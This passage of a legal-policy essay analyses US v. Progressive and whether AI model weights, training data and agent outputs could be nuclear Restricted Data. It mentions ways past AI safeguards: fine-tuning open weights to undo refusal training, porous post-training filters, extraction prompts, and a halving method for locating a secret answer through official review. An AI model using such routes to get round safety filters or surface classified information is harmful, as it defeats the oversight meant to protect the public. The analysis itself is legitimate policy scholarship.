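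Warren's reading of "reason to believe" was more significant. Knoll and Day had sworn that they had no reason to believe the article would hurt the United States, and Knoll was "totally convinced" that it would do good. Warren found that they did have reason to believe it would do harm, because the documents showed that not all the data was public "in the same fashion, if it is available at all". The test therefore appears to be objective, so that sincere disagreement with the government is no defense if the facts would lead a reasonable person to expect harm. The government had argued that DOE's warnings themselves gave the editors reason to believe. Warren recorded those warnings in his findings but did not rule that a warning is always enough.

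Warren then turned to the Constitution. The Supreme Court justices who ruled for the newspapers in the Pentagon Papers case had not agreed on a single test. Justice Potter Stewart, in the most quoted opinion, would have allowed a prior restraint only if disclosure "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Warren gave three reasons why that case was different. The Pentagon Papers were history, three to twenty years old. The government had shown little danger from them beyond embarrassment. And in 1971 it had no specific statute to rely on, but Congress had passed one for nuclear information. Quist described the 1946 Act and its successor as the only American statutes to set up a program for restricting the spread of information.

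Warren also found that the article met Stewart's test, which he paraphrased as "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm". He likened the article to news of troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had mentioned in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) as something a government might stop the press from printing. He added that the danger alone would have led him to grant the injunction even if the Act had not authorized one, so the result does not strictly depend on the born secret doctrine.

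Finally, the judge compared the possible mistakes. A wrong ruling against the magazine would "seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights". A wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He reasoned that a later court could correct the first mistake but could not undo the deaths caused by the second, and he called this difference the "disparity of risk".

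Even so, Warren was reluctant to issue the injunction. He first offered the two sides a panel of five mediators, who would try to agree on deletions within ten days. The panel would have two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. According to a newspaper report from that week, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, he issued the injunction after this last-minute plea failed.

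### How the case fell apart

The government had a problem from the beginning, because suing over the article confirmed that it was accurate. DeVolpi and colleagues quote a then-secret memorandum in which government lawyers admitted that the lawsuit showed Morland's account to be "essentially correct". Several officials and experts then swore to the account's accuracy in public affidavits. Before March 1979, a foreign scientist reading Morland's article would have had to guess whether it was right.

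DeVolpi and colleagues complained about these confirmations in a letter to Senator John Glenn. After five or six weeks, Glenn's committee sent the letter to DOE for comment, and DOE classified it. The Daily Californian, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed it anyway.

An ACLU researcher damaged the government's case more seriously by finding a government report on weapons development on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. Officials had declassified it by mistake, and the public had been able to read it for several years. It contained experimental details as well as general concepts, so it went beyond anything in Morland's article. Warren had stated in his findings that a correct description of the American design existed "nowhere in the public domain."

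The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, and on June 15 he refused, ruling that a mistaken declassification had not put the report in the public domain. This is a defensible reading of the Act, since nobody had decided that the report was safe to publish. Under that reading, information could stay RD while sitting on a library shelf. But the ruling is hard to defend on the question of harm, because a foreign government could use the report whether or not its declassification was a mistake.

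The magazine appealed. Both the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit and the Supreme Court declined to expedite the case, so the injunction stayed in force over the summer. By the September appeal hearing, the government had moved away from the Pentagon Papers test and was arguing that the First Amendment does not protect technical information. The Chicago Tribune called this "particularly disturbing" in an age when so many public disputes are technical. Later cases on whether computer code counts as speech have made the argument harder to sustain.

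The case ended because of Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. Contestants' designs went to DOE for clearance, and the first one DOE classified would win. Hansen had not seen Morland's article. In a letter to Senator Charles Percy, he described his own design and asked why the government had not prosecuted several prominent scientists who he believed had revealed more. DOE classified the letter and obtained an order against the Daily Californian. On September 16 another newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, printed the letter.

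The government dropped its case the next day, saying that the letter had made the secret public. DeVolpi and colleagues suspect that officials were relieved because they could drop the case without damaging the born secret reading. A remark by James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Energy, gives this some support. When a newspaper editor asked him during the case whether the government had sued for the precedent or because of the article itself, he answered, "Both. Either would be sufficient." By September a favorable precedent looked much less likely.

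*Wrestling with Leviathan*, which the magazine published in November 1979, reported that the Justice Department had asked the court to declare the case moot, meaning that nothing was left to decide, and to keep some of the legal papers secret permanently. The magazine wanted a ruling and was resisting both requests. Morland's article, which a court order had blocked for about six months, appeared the same month. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the affair.

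### Criticism of the ruling

The most damaging criticism of Warren's ruling is that it relied on a harm that was only possible. Stewart wrote that disclosure must "surely" cause immediate damage. Warren found that the article "could possibly" help a country move faster, and that country would still have needed a large industry and years of work. He called the harm "direct" and "immediate" in his formal findings, but the immediate effect he identified was to speed up a long process. When he compared the possible mistakes, he weighed a certain loss of free speech against a possible catastrophe without estimating how likely the catastrophe was. A judge who reasons this way will always rule for the government if the feared disaster is large enough.

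DeVolpi and colleagues also criticize how the court established the facts. They believe the affidavits accusing Morland of having inside help strongly influenced Warren, but the defense could not discuss them openly. The magazine's lawyers had obtained clearances and could read the secret filings. Morland and the editors had refused clearances, which would have restricted what they could publish, so their lawyers could not tell them what the filings contained. Warren had to settle a technical dispute between physicists without the independent experts the ACLU had wanted, though he could not have checked the physics himself.

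The four physicists did not want to abolish nuclear secrecy. They distinguished information that a competent scientist can deduce from information that requires experiments, such as the results of nuclear tests. In their view, the government can protect test results but cannot keep deducible ideas secret for long, and trying mostly hampers public debate. They thought the Act should not cover data that someone has deduced from public information. The distinction is useful, though what people can deduce depends on who they are and what help they have.

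Morland argued that a more qualified person working for a foreign government could ask better questions and get the answers faster. In his view, this kind of secrecy therefore did little to stop other countries, but discouraged Americans from debating weapons policy because they assumed that only insiders knew the truth. He also complained that the government's enforcement of the Act had been "non-existent, inconsistent and inequitable".

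### The case for the ruling

Warren's ruling is easier to defend as a temporary measure, because a court can later lift an injunction but can't undo publication. He was deciding only whether the government was reasonably likely to win and what might happen before a final ruling, not whether the article was illegal.

Some of the evidence of danger also came from people with no obvious reason to exaggerate. Kosta Tsipis, an academic physicist who gave evidence as a friend of the court, thought the article contained far less than a country would need to build the weapon, but accepted that it could shorten the time required. One of the four physicists, George Stanford, had warned the magazine before the government became involved that publication might prompt research that would not otherwise begin. The Federation of American Scientists, which opposed excessive secrecy, urged the magazine to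 accept deletions, although the federation's director had not read the article.

The ruling may also have done the magazine little harm. Warren saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy, and the four physicists had told the editors that many of the details did not seem relevant. This is probably the best argument for the ruling, but Morland was also trying to prove that an outsider could find the secret, which is hard to do without showing what he had found.

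A short pause in publication while qualified people checked the claims seems reasonable on the evidence available in March 1979, but the finding that the article met Stewart's test does not. There was little reason to keep the injunction in place after the discovery in the Los Alamos library.

### What authority remains

*United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the October 1 entry from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, contains only the case's details and the word "DISMISSED". The appeals court neither approved nor rejected Warren's reasoning. The Supreme Court only refused to speed up the appeal, which was not a view on the merits. That leaves a preliminary injunction from one district judge, who found the government likely to succeed and never held a trial.

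Warren's opinion does not bind other judges, because it came from a district court. Government lawyers can cite it, and another judge can find it persuasive or ignore it. The encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* (Parker, 2009) states that the opinion "continues to provide precedent" for classification cases, which is true only in this weak sense. In the New York Times in September 1979, the columnist Anthony Lewis wrote that the six months of actual restraint would be "a dangerous precedent ready for use by other Administrations". No administration has yet used that precedent to put the born secret doctrine before a court again.

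The opinion would help the government most where Warren applied the Act to a writer outside government and accepted that a skilled person could turn partly public material into something a court may suppress. It would help less against an AI developer that did not know what its model could produce, because Warren had a finished manuscript with the disputed passages marked, and DOE had told the editors exactly what it objected to before they decided to publish.

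## Whether training data and model weights can be Restricted Data

Nobody can read a model's weights the way Judge Warren could read the passages that DOE wanted to keep out of *The Progressive*. Anyone applying the Act to weights therefore has to decide what it means for a file of numbers to contain Restricted Data.

DOE's regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations distinguishes information from the document or file that holds it, which it calls "matter". Matter can take any form, and it is classified if it "contains or reveals" classified information. Strictly speaking, RD is the information itself, and a report or a weights file is matter that may contain it. Asking whether a model is RD therefore means asking whether its weights contain or reveal RD.

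It is easier to decide whether training data are Restricted Data than whether weights are. A training set is a collection of ordinary text, so a secret report has the same legal status there as in a filing cabinet. Whether weights are Restricted Data depends largely on what the developer trained the model on.

### Models trained on secret data

The weapons laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains the nuclear stockpile, expect to train models on RD. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in an NNSA office, said in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) that the agency would need to "train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets".

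DOE's published rules do not settle whether the weights of such a model are classified, though DOE may have answered the question in a classification guide that the public cannot read. The most relevant rule is *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), an order that DOE approved on August 5 to replace one from 2011. It covers RD and FRD about nuclear weapons in any form, "including electronic and digital", and binds DOE staff and the contractors whose contracts include it. The order does not mention AI, but a weights file is digital matter, so the order applies to any weights that contain weapon data.

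The order also abolished Sigma 18, a special access category for information that would help another country build a weapon based on an American one. The category had included "weapon design codes", which are computer programs for simulating weapons. Abolishing it removed an extra access rule but did not declassify the programs. They are probably the closest precedent for model weights, because DOE treated them as weapon data even though they calculate answers to problems rather than describe a weapon as a report does.

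DOE's general policy on AI also suggests that the department expects restrictions on data to also apply to models trained on that data. The policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires staff to obey the markings on any data they use to train a model. They must also control access to models, and to fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialized set of data), in proportion to "the sensitivity of the data involved". The policy exempts research and national security systems, so it probably does not govern a classified model at a weapons laboratory.

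Guidance for the rest of the government is less helpful. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees ordinary classified information. *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026) bars agency staff from entering classified information into an AI system connected to networks not approved for that information. The notice covers what people put into a system but not the status of the weights after training, and it rests on executive orders rather than the Atomic Energy Act.

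A laboratory can handle model weights under its rules for anything it produces on a classified computer. Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started With Classified* tells staff to protect such material at the highest level and category they believe it contains. If they are unsure, they use the highest level approved for the whole system until a trained reviewer has examined the material. A laboratory that fine-tunes a model on RD should therefore treat the new weights as RD from the start.

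A reviewer may never be able to lift this presumption, because reviewers compare the statements in a document with a classification guide, and weights contain no statements to compare. A reviewer could question the model instead, but even many harmless answers would not show that the next one would be harmless.

Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have already moved model weights between sites. According to Sandia Lab News, the three laboratories trained a prototype, named Chandler, without pooling their data. Each laboratory trained a copy on its own data. Software then averaged the three sets of weights and sent the result back for the next round. The laboratories had first signed an agreement on how to manage data and transfer weights.

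The laboratories could move the weights but not the data, which is only weak evidence that they consider weights less sensitive. The article does not describe the prototype's data as classified, and all three laboratories are allowed to hold RD anyway. The team's plans are more informative, because it is still working to ensure that the model "will not memorize or replicate the shared data", which would be unnecessary if weights never carried any of that data.

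Even inside a laboratory, a model trained on many secret projects would be difficult to share. The August 2026 order allows weapon data on a network only if each user has a need to know "the specific information being accessed". That rule works for separate files, but someone who can question a model may be able to extract anything it has learned.

The Pentagon has a similar problem with its plan to train copies of commercial models on classified military data, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy at Google and OpenAI, was less worried about the public seeing the secrets than about people with different levels of access using the same model. A blog post hosted by Canisius University goes further, arguing that if a model approved for Secret information gave a Top Secret answer,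 the model itself would be Top Secret, and its operators would have to take it offline and clean the machines. This is one person's opinion, but it follows naturally from a rule that covers anything that "contains or reveals" a secret.

### Moving a model in and out of a classified network

OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes an agreement with the laboratories to put one of the company's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. In 2025 the laboratory moved Venado to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by that August it was running OpenAI's o3 model there for researchers from all three weapons laboratories working on subjects such as the aging of plutonium.

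*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a passage from Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), which says that an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the o3 weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases in May 2025. The guards were presumably protecting OpenAI's property rather than a nuclear secret, since OpenAI was already selling access to o3 to the public.

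Moving an unclassified model into a classified network is legally simple. The laboratory has to check that the software is safe to run, but nobody has to search the weights for government secrets. Using the model does not change its weights, so they stay identical to the copy OpenAI keeps, which a technician could confirm by comparing the files. The computer stores the researchers' questions and the model's answers separately from the weights, if at all, and those records may well be classified. OpenAI's copy therefore does not become classified when Los Alamos uses another copy for classified work.

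Fine-tuning a model on classified data makes it much harder to move the model out of a classified system. An article from AFCEA, a military communications association, describes training a model on unclassified military text and then on large libraries of classified data inside a system cut off from the internet. It calls the second stage "Getting a Clearance". Fine-tuning usually changes many of the weights by small amounts, and nobody can tell from the new weights which secrets they reflect.

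Under the Code of Federal Regulations, DOE must review anything that might contain RD before public release, and RD is never declassified automatically with age. For documents, the regulation recommends putting the secret parts in a classified addendum so that the rest can be public. This doesn't work for a fine-tuned weights file, because the secret information isn't in a separate passage that can be removed.

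A laboratory can avoid some of this by planning ahead. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights alone and store the changes in a separate, smaller file, which can stay on the classified network. The laboratory can also keep the secret documents in a database that the model searches when it answers a question, so that they never affect the weights. Either way, the original model stays free of the secrets, but the laboratory still cannot release the file or the database.

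### Leaked pages in civilian training data

A company that trains a model on the open web may have collected RD without seeking it. The government releases secret documents by mistake often enough that Congress has passed two laws about it. The Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018) explains that agencies must check historical records page by page before declassifying them, unless the files are "highly unlikely" to contain RD or FRD. Congress later extended the requirement to records that were already public. DOE also reports inadvertent releases to congressional committees every three months, according to its *Classification Policy, Guidance & Reports*.

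Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an unauthorized disclosure of Restricted Data "does not automatically result in its declassification", though DOE will consider declassifying the information if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. Judge Warren took a similar view of the report on the open shelves at Los Alamos. Restricted Data posted on a public website therefore remains Restricted Data, even when a company copies it into a training set.

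In one respect, this company is in a weaker position than the owners of SILEX were. A leaked government report is not privately generated, even if many companies have copied it, so the rule about signed determinations does not protect the company. An ordinary reviewer could find that the training set contains RD.

The regulation also requires "any person" who possesses matter that might contain RD to have DOE review it before public release. Read literally, that would cover a developer about to publish the weights of a model trained on the web. It would also cover web archives and many libraries, so DOE is very unlikely to intend it to apply that widely.

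### Why developers cannot find out which pages matter

The Department of Energy's own policy keeps it from telling developers which pages to leave out, which would be the obvious remedy. Its *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) forbids people with clearances to comment on classified information that has become public. "Comment" includes anything that would help a person without a clearance find the information, or confirm that it is classified or accurate.

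DOE's detailed guidance shows how seriously it takes the risk that staff will reveal a secret by pointing to it. Cleared staff may read a public article that contains RD, but they may not annotate it to show which part is secret. They may collect public documents on a broad subject such as nuclear weapons, but not a set limited to documents that contain classified information. DOE advises staff against saying "no comment" selectively, since that would give the answer away, and suggests saying that they do not comment on "this type of information". In some cases, cleaning a computer after somebody has opened a leaked document may do harm by drawing attention to the document.

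A list of web pages for AI developers to exclude would be the kind of collection that the policy prohibits. It would also be very useful to a foreign weapons program, and DOE could not expect it to stay secret once dozens of companies had it. DOE could filter the training data itself, but anyone who compared the filtered set with the original could work out the list.

Developers cannot rely on classification markings either. According to the bulletin, marked documents that are public may be leaks or may have been properly declassified, and the National Archives has released documents that still carry their old markings. Other public documents contain RD but have no markings. DOE's public list of key words is no substitute. It includes the names of sites, organizations and people as well as technical terms, and DOE warns in the list that "this book will not help you determine what is and what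 isn't classified". A developer who removed every page containing a listed word would lose much of the history of the Manhattan Project.

The policy allows DOE to tell a person who submits a document for review what it found, which might help with one suspicious report but not with billions of web pages. DOE can also discuss public documents officially when safety, public health "or other concerns" make this necessary. Excluding whole subjects from the training data is probably the most practical approach. If DOE recommended leaving out a broad area of weapons literature, most of it harmless, it would not reveal which documents were secret. The developer would lose some useful text, and the model might still learn the same facts from pages outside the excluded area.

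DOE's silence made sense when the main danger was that an official would confirm a newspaper story. It is more harmful now, because a developer who does not know that a page is secret will copy it into one training set after another.

### What weights store

Whether a model's weights contain Restricted Data after training on a page that does depends on what the model retained from that page.

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. When it predicts badly, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. If the same passage appears many times, these adjustments can accumulate until the model reproduces it word for word, which is called memorization. To test for it, researchers give the model the start of a passage and check whether it continues exactly, or generate a large amount of text and search for matches with known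 documents. They have recovered names, contact details and long passages of published writing this way, a process called extraction.

Larger models tend to memorize more of their training data, and models are much more likely to memorize text that is repeated in it, such as a leaked document that hundreds of websites have copied. A page that appears once in a very large training set may leave no recoverable trace. A failed attempt to extract a text does not prove that the model hasn't memorized it, because another prompt might have worked.

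If somebody can extract a passage of secret text from a model, it is hard to deny that the weights contain it, even though nobody can see the passage by looking at the numbers. A compressed file can't be read that way either, but it contains a document if a program can recover it, and here the model itself is that program.

Exact copying is too narrow a test, though, because RD is the fact and not its wording. A model that could not reproduce the original sentences but could state the secret in other words would reveal the same RD. It might have learned the fact from websites that paraphrased the leaked page, even if the page itself was never in the training set.

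Most of what a model learns is less specific than this. Training on textbooks, software and scientific papers gives it a general ability to solve equations, write programs and reason about materials. That ability is spread over a very large number of weights, which the model also uses to answer questions about cooking and contract law. If the training data contained no secret document or paraphrase of one, the weights hold no stored secret to extract. The model might still derive a secret from ordinary physics, but that raises separate questions.

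It can be difficult to tell from an answer alone whether the model recalled it or derived it. The developer can search its training data for a matching passage, but outsiders usually can't, since many developers publish a model's weights without its training data. Two identical answers could have different legal status depending on how the models arrived at them, because the developer can argue that an answer needs a signed determination only if the model worked it out independently.

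### Open and closed weights

Zhang and Henderson suggest that whether a model is born secret also depends on who can use its weights. They argue that an open-weight model might be born secret if nuclear information is embedded in it "in a way that can be retrieved publicly". The model, or perhaps only the weights responsible for the nuclear information, would then be secret from the moment training encoded that information. They think the model might not be born secret, "only its outputs", if the developer can stop it from communicating the secrets.

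A company can put filters between a closed model and its users, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters and fine-tune it to undo its refusal training.

However, the distinction does not fit the Act's definition of RD. Section 11(y) covers "all data concerning" the listed subjects and does not mention safeguards. A warhead drawing is RD even when it is locked in a safe, and by the same reasoning a filter would not take a closed model outside the definition. DOE's undue risk test for new information does not support the distinction either, because it is based on the consequences of disclosure rather than its likelihood.

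It is also unclear when weights would become RD. A developer may finish training a model in March and decide in June whether to publish the weights. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights become RD when training encodes the information, in which case the June decision cannot change their status, but if they become RD only on publication, they were not born secret. Zhang and Henderson also describe safeguards added after training as "fairly porous", so on their view a closed model might become RD whenever a user found a way past its filters.

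The suggestion that only some of the weights might be secret faces a technical difficulty. Researchers can sometimes trace a particular fact to one part of a model, but the weights there usually affect other outputs too, and the fact can't be recovered from them without the rest of the model. A court therefore could not order a developer to delete the secret weights in the way that Warren ordered the magazine to withhold certain passages.

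The distinction between open and closed models works much better as an account of who communicates RD. The Act prohibits communicating and disclosing RD. A company that keeps a memorized secret behind an effective filter has not disclosed it to its users, but one that publishes the same weights may have disclosed it to everyone. On this view, open and closed copies of a model have the same status, but their developers have done different things with them. This seems closer to the Act, though it is worse for closed developers, who could be holding RD on servers that DOE has never approved for it.

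### Weights as a capability

The opposite view is that weights are not "data concerning" weapons. A physicist with years of study could probably work out things the government keeps secret, but nobody considers the physicist Restricted Data. If the physicist has held a clearance, the law restricts what they may tell others but does not classify the physicist. On this view, a trained model is a capability, like the physicist's expertise, and the Act applies only when someone uses the model to produce particular information.

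This argument is strongest for a general-purpose model with no secrets in its training data. Its weights concern nuclear weapons only in the sense that they concern every other subject. Since DOE presumes that basic science is unclassified, it would be strange if a file that encodes skill in basic science were RD. The literal reading also seems too broad, since it could make a university's physics software RD because a skilled user might apply it to a weapon.

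The argument that weights hold a capability rather than Restricted Data is much weaker for a model that has memorized a secret passage, because the weights file contains that passage. Anyone who downloads the file can extract the passage without knowing any physics. Unlike a physicist's memory, the file can be copied and posted online, and it easily fits DOE's definition of matter.

The Act can also cover tools. DOE's treatment of weapon design codes shows that a program for calculating answers can be weapon data. A design code differs from ordinary engineering software in how closely it is tied to weapons. DOE uses a similar test for some data on the properties of materials, which it presumes to be RD if they are "principally useful only" for designing and analyzing nuclear weapons. If applied to weights, this test would cover a model that a laboratory had built from secret data to work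 on weapons, but not a general-purpose model.

A company could fine-tune a private model on thousands of declassified reports and journal articles about nuclear weapons. None of these documents is secret, but under the Code of Federal Regulations, DOE can classify a large collection of unclassified items if their "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value. The company's training set would involve a great deal of selection, far more than a general crawl of the web.

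Since the collection is private, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would probably have to sign a determination before it became RD. The training set might qualify even if the weights did not, because a reader can see what it brings together. To show that the weights qualified, DOE would need evidence that they reveal more than the separate documents do, and the only practical way to get it would be to have people with clearances question the model.

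## When a model works out nuclear weapons information for itself

A model's answer fits the Act's definition more easily than the model's weights do, because an answer consists of statements that somebody can compare with a secret. On the born secret reading, a correct answer about weapon design is Restricted Data (RD) as soon as the model generates it, even if nobody has read it. The Code of Federal Regulations defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge". Knowledge may require a person who has it, but a number in a file is data even if nobody opens the file.

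Zhang and Henderson single out AI systems that do research on their own and might "reconstruct nuclear secrets through tool use". Such a system, usually called an agent, is a model connected to software that lets it search for papers, write and run programs, and use the results to decide what to try next, sometimes for hours without a person checking. Zhang and Henderson do not settle when information that an agent puts together becomes "born classified".

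This became a practical question in 2026, when AI systems solved long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, sometimes with very little human help. A developer can no longer assume that its model only repeats published work. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) describes a DOE program, created by executive order in November 2025, that aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade by connecting supercomputers, laboratories, datasets and AI systems. None of this shows that an AI system can design a weapon, and a computer can check a proof far more easily than anyone can check a weapon design.

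### One question, step by step

Suppose a company with no government contract and no cleared staff sells access to an AI agent. A user asks it how some part of a weapon works. The agent collects forty public papers, none of them containing leaked secrets, and finds that they disagree on one point. It runs simulations with ordinary physics software to settle it, then writes an answer that happens to match something DOE keeps secret.

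| Step | What is RD on the born secret reading | Who holds it | Who knows it is RD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user asks | Normally nothing | Nobody | Not applicable |
| The agent collects papers | Probably nothing | Nobody | Not applicable |
| The agent runs simulations | The result that settles the disagreement | The company, and any firm whose computers it rents | Nobody |
| The answer appears in the chat window | The same result, now in words | The user and the company | Nobody |
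| The company stores a log | The same result, in every copy | The company and any backup provider | Nobody |

The secret first exists as a few numbers in a temporary file, which the agent may delete a minute later. If it does, then on a literal reading of the Act, the company has created and destroyed Restricted Data that no person saw.

The log lasts longer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, matter includes electronic data "at rest or in transit", which fits a stored log and a chat message well. Read literally, the regulation also requires anyone who generates matter that might contain RD to protect it at the highest level it might merit. A trained reviewer must examine the matter if its holder keeps it for more than 180 days. The company has no such reviewer and no reason to pick this log out of millions.

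It is also unclear who generated the answer. The regulation's definition of a "person" includes individuals, companies and governments but not software, so the user, the company or both must have generated it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI, treats a language model as a tool that people use to create text, not as a speaker with its own rights. On that view the user seems to be the author, but this user typed only one sentence and the company's system did the research.

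The company would probably still have the protection of a signed determination even if the user were in another country. One section of the regulation requires a signed determination for information generated by "persons in the United States". But another refers only to "private entities", and DOE used an earlier version of that section for SILEX, an Australian technology.

If that protection applies, nothing in the table is Restricted Data until someone signs, though DOE might still argue that the answer only repeats an existing secret.

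The Department of Energy's August 2026 order on weapon data would require staff at a weapons laboratory to verify a recipient's clearance and need to know before sending the same answer. A commercial chat service usually shows the user each part of an answer as the model produces it, so nobody could do this check in time.

### Why nobody involved can tell

To find out whether the model's answer is secret, someone with a clearance and access to DOE's classification guides has to compare the answer with them. *Management of Restricted Data*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires agencies to limit even unclassified guides to people who need them for their work.

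The Department of Energy's public documents give developers little help in working out which weapon designs are under extra restrictions. Its *Nuclear Counterterrorism* (2026), an order approved in August, covers improvised nuclear devices, which are weapons that someone designs, builds or modifies outside an official government agency. The order places extra restrictions on "crude, simple, or innovative" designs, but not on all improvised devices, and refers the reader to a separate classification guide for details.

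Developers can still screen conversations by subject or apparent danger. Anthropic built a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) that, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), judges whether a conversation is likely to cause harm. This doesn't determine whether an answer is RD, because an answer that looks harmless might contain a secret, while a frightening one might contain only declassified history.

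The company could submit the answer for review, since the Department of Energy's "no comment" policy lets officials tell a submitter the result. But if an official replies that the answer is classified, the company will have good reason to think it is right, or at least close, when before it had only a plausible answer from a system that makes mistakes.

Repeated questions would make this worse. Morland tested his diagrams on people in a similar way, and a model can produce variations much faster than he could draw them. Suppose it writes 1,024 versions of an explanation, exactly one of which is correct and secret. If officials would say whether a given batch contained a secret, someone could find it in ten replies by submitting half of the remaining versions each time. DOE would presumably stop replying well before that, and in a real review several versions might each contain something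 secret. Still, if DOE checked AI answers one at a time, every reply would give away some information.

Giving clearances to a few employees would solve only part of the problem. Those employees could recognize a secret in a log but could not tell their colleagues why they had deleted it. If they blocked only the secret answers, users could work out from what was missing where the secrets were. Blocking a much wider subject would work better, and the company can do that without clearances.

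### Wrong and partly right answers

The Act covers "all data concerning" the design of weapons and does not require the data to be true. Read literally, it means that a design that could never work would be RD, and so would a novelist's description of a bomb if it were detailed enough. DOE's undue risk test usually avoids this result, because releasing an unworkable design would seldom be dangerous.

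However, there is a good security reason to classify incorrect designs too. If DOE classified only designs that worked, classifying a design would confirm that it worked. Charles Hansen's hydrogen bomb contest relied on this inference.

DOE's counterterrorism order defines an improvised nuclear device to include one that only "appears to have, or is claimed to have" the ability to produce a nuclear explosion. Officials can therefore apply the order to a device without first working out whether it would explode. The definition binds DOE and its contractors and does not change the meaning of RD, but it suggests that the department does not want its controls to depend on proof that a design works.

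Partly right answers are probably more common than completely wrong ones, and they are easier to deal with, because a reviewer can consider each statement separately. An answer might explain a secret principle correctly but get every dimension wrong. The device would fail, but the explanation could still be RD.

Judging whether a whole design is right is much harder. The historian Wellerstein argues in *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) that the hardest part of designing a nuclear weapon is being confident that it will work as expected. American and Soviet designers got that confidence from thousands of test explosions, which they used to calibrate their equations. Wellerstein found no sign in the experiment's summary report that anyone except the young physicists who took part thought their design would work as expected. He also doubted that anyone could simulate a specific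 weapon from first principles, "even today".

AI may have weakened that last point since 2012, but an agent with only public sources still lacks the secret test results. So the company could have a design that convinces its own engineers but is wrong. A reviewer with a classification guide could identify the secret concepts in it but would probably need a weapons laboratory to judge the rest of the design.

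### When public facts become secret together

In the *Progressive* case, the government argued that Morland had turned public facts into a secret by combining them. AI agents routinely combine public facts, so it matters how far this theory goes. The current regulation allows a reviewer to classify a document if unclassified facts, "when combined in a specific way", produce a classified statement. Quist examined the idea in two chapters on classification.

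Most of the examples in Quist's *Classification of Associations of Information* (1993) concern links to a secret program. An ordinary chemical is not secret, but its use in a particular secret process may be. Quist mentions a document that was published under another person's name because the real author's name would have made it classified. This kind of secrecy fits an AI company poorly, because a model that names the chemical from public sources is only guessing, whereas a laboratory employee who names it confirms the link.

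Quist's *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1993) applies more directly to agents. It starts from a DOE rule, the keystone principle, under which officials must not divide classified information so that every part is unclassified. Any classified whole must therefore contain at least one classified part, so someone who only gathers unclassified parts, adding nothing, cannot produce a secret. Classifying the result would be pointless anyway, because an adversary could gather the same parts.

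Quist also argues that if releasing each unclassified item does zero damage, releasing all of them together does zero damage. This is less convincing, because it assumes that the total damage is the sum of the damage from each item, and two harmless facts can imply a harmful third. Quist deals with such cases by making an exception for compilers who add substance, such as expert judgment about what to select or new critical comments.

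In the worked example, collecting the forty papers is gathering, which a clerk could do. Running a simulation to settle the disagreement between them adds information that none of them contained. Quist's distinction supports treating the simulation as the point where the secret appears. It also means that an agent that only summarized the papers, without judging between them, should not have produced RD.

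Better AI changes what counts as expert judgment. Selecting the right papers once took a specialist, and Quist could reasonably treat the selection as the specialist's contribution. If anyone can get the same selection from a cheap model, it starts to look like clerical work. Under a similar test in DOE's regulation, officials must consider whether new information is "readily apparent to knowledgeable observers". If several public models gave the same answer to an ordinary question, DOE would find it hard to argue that the answer was not readily apparent.

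DOE might draw the opposite conclusion from the keystone principle, that if software can assemble the secret from public pieces, officials should have kept one of those pieces secret. But it is usually too late to make one secret, because the pieces are already in libraries and training sets.

If completeness can make a collection of information secret, an AI company's log might also contain a secret that the company has never shown to any user. Quist describes a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, and asks whether the locations of 499 would be classified. In the case of a log, a hundred users might each ask an agent about a small part of a subject. None would receive anything close to a complete account, but the log would contain all the parts. Quist would answer that the log is not secret unless somebody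 has added something to it, which seems right for a file that nobody has organized.

### Could produce and has produced

If nobody asks the agent about the weapon, the model still has the same abilities, but no simulation has run and no answer exists. The born secret doctrine fits this case badly, because the Act refers to "data" and there is no fact for it to cover.

The rest of the classification system is also designed for information that already exists. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, RD can be given a level such as Secret only if an official "is able to identify or describe" the damage it could cause. An official could do this for a particular answer but would struggle to do it for everything a model might work out. Similarly, Section 142 of the Act lets DOE declassify information, but DOE cannot sensibly do so for an answer that nobody has produced.

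Government testing mostly measures ability. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), an official describes a national security need to test AI's "ability to generate outputs" that could pose nuclear or radiological risks. Testing this is sensible because officials want to know about a danger before it happens, but the definition of RD doesn't include abilities.

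Once somebody has found a short prompt that reliably makes a model state a secret, the model and the prompt together arguably reveal it about as well as a document would. The comparison to a document is weaker for an agent that needs forty papers, a physics program and several hours of computing, because much of what produced the answer was never in the model. Another agent with a different model might reach the same result from the same papers.

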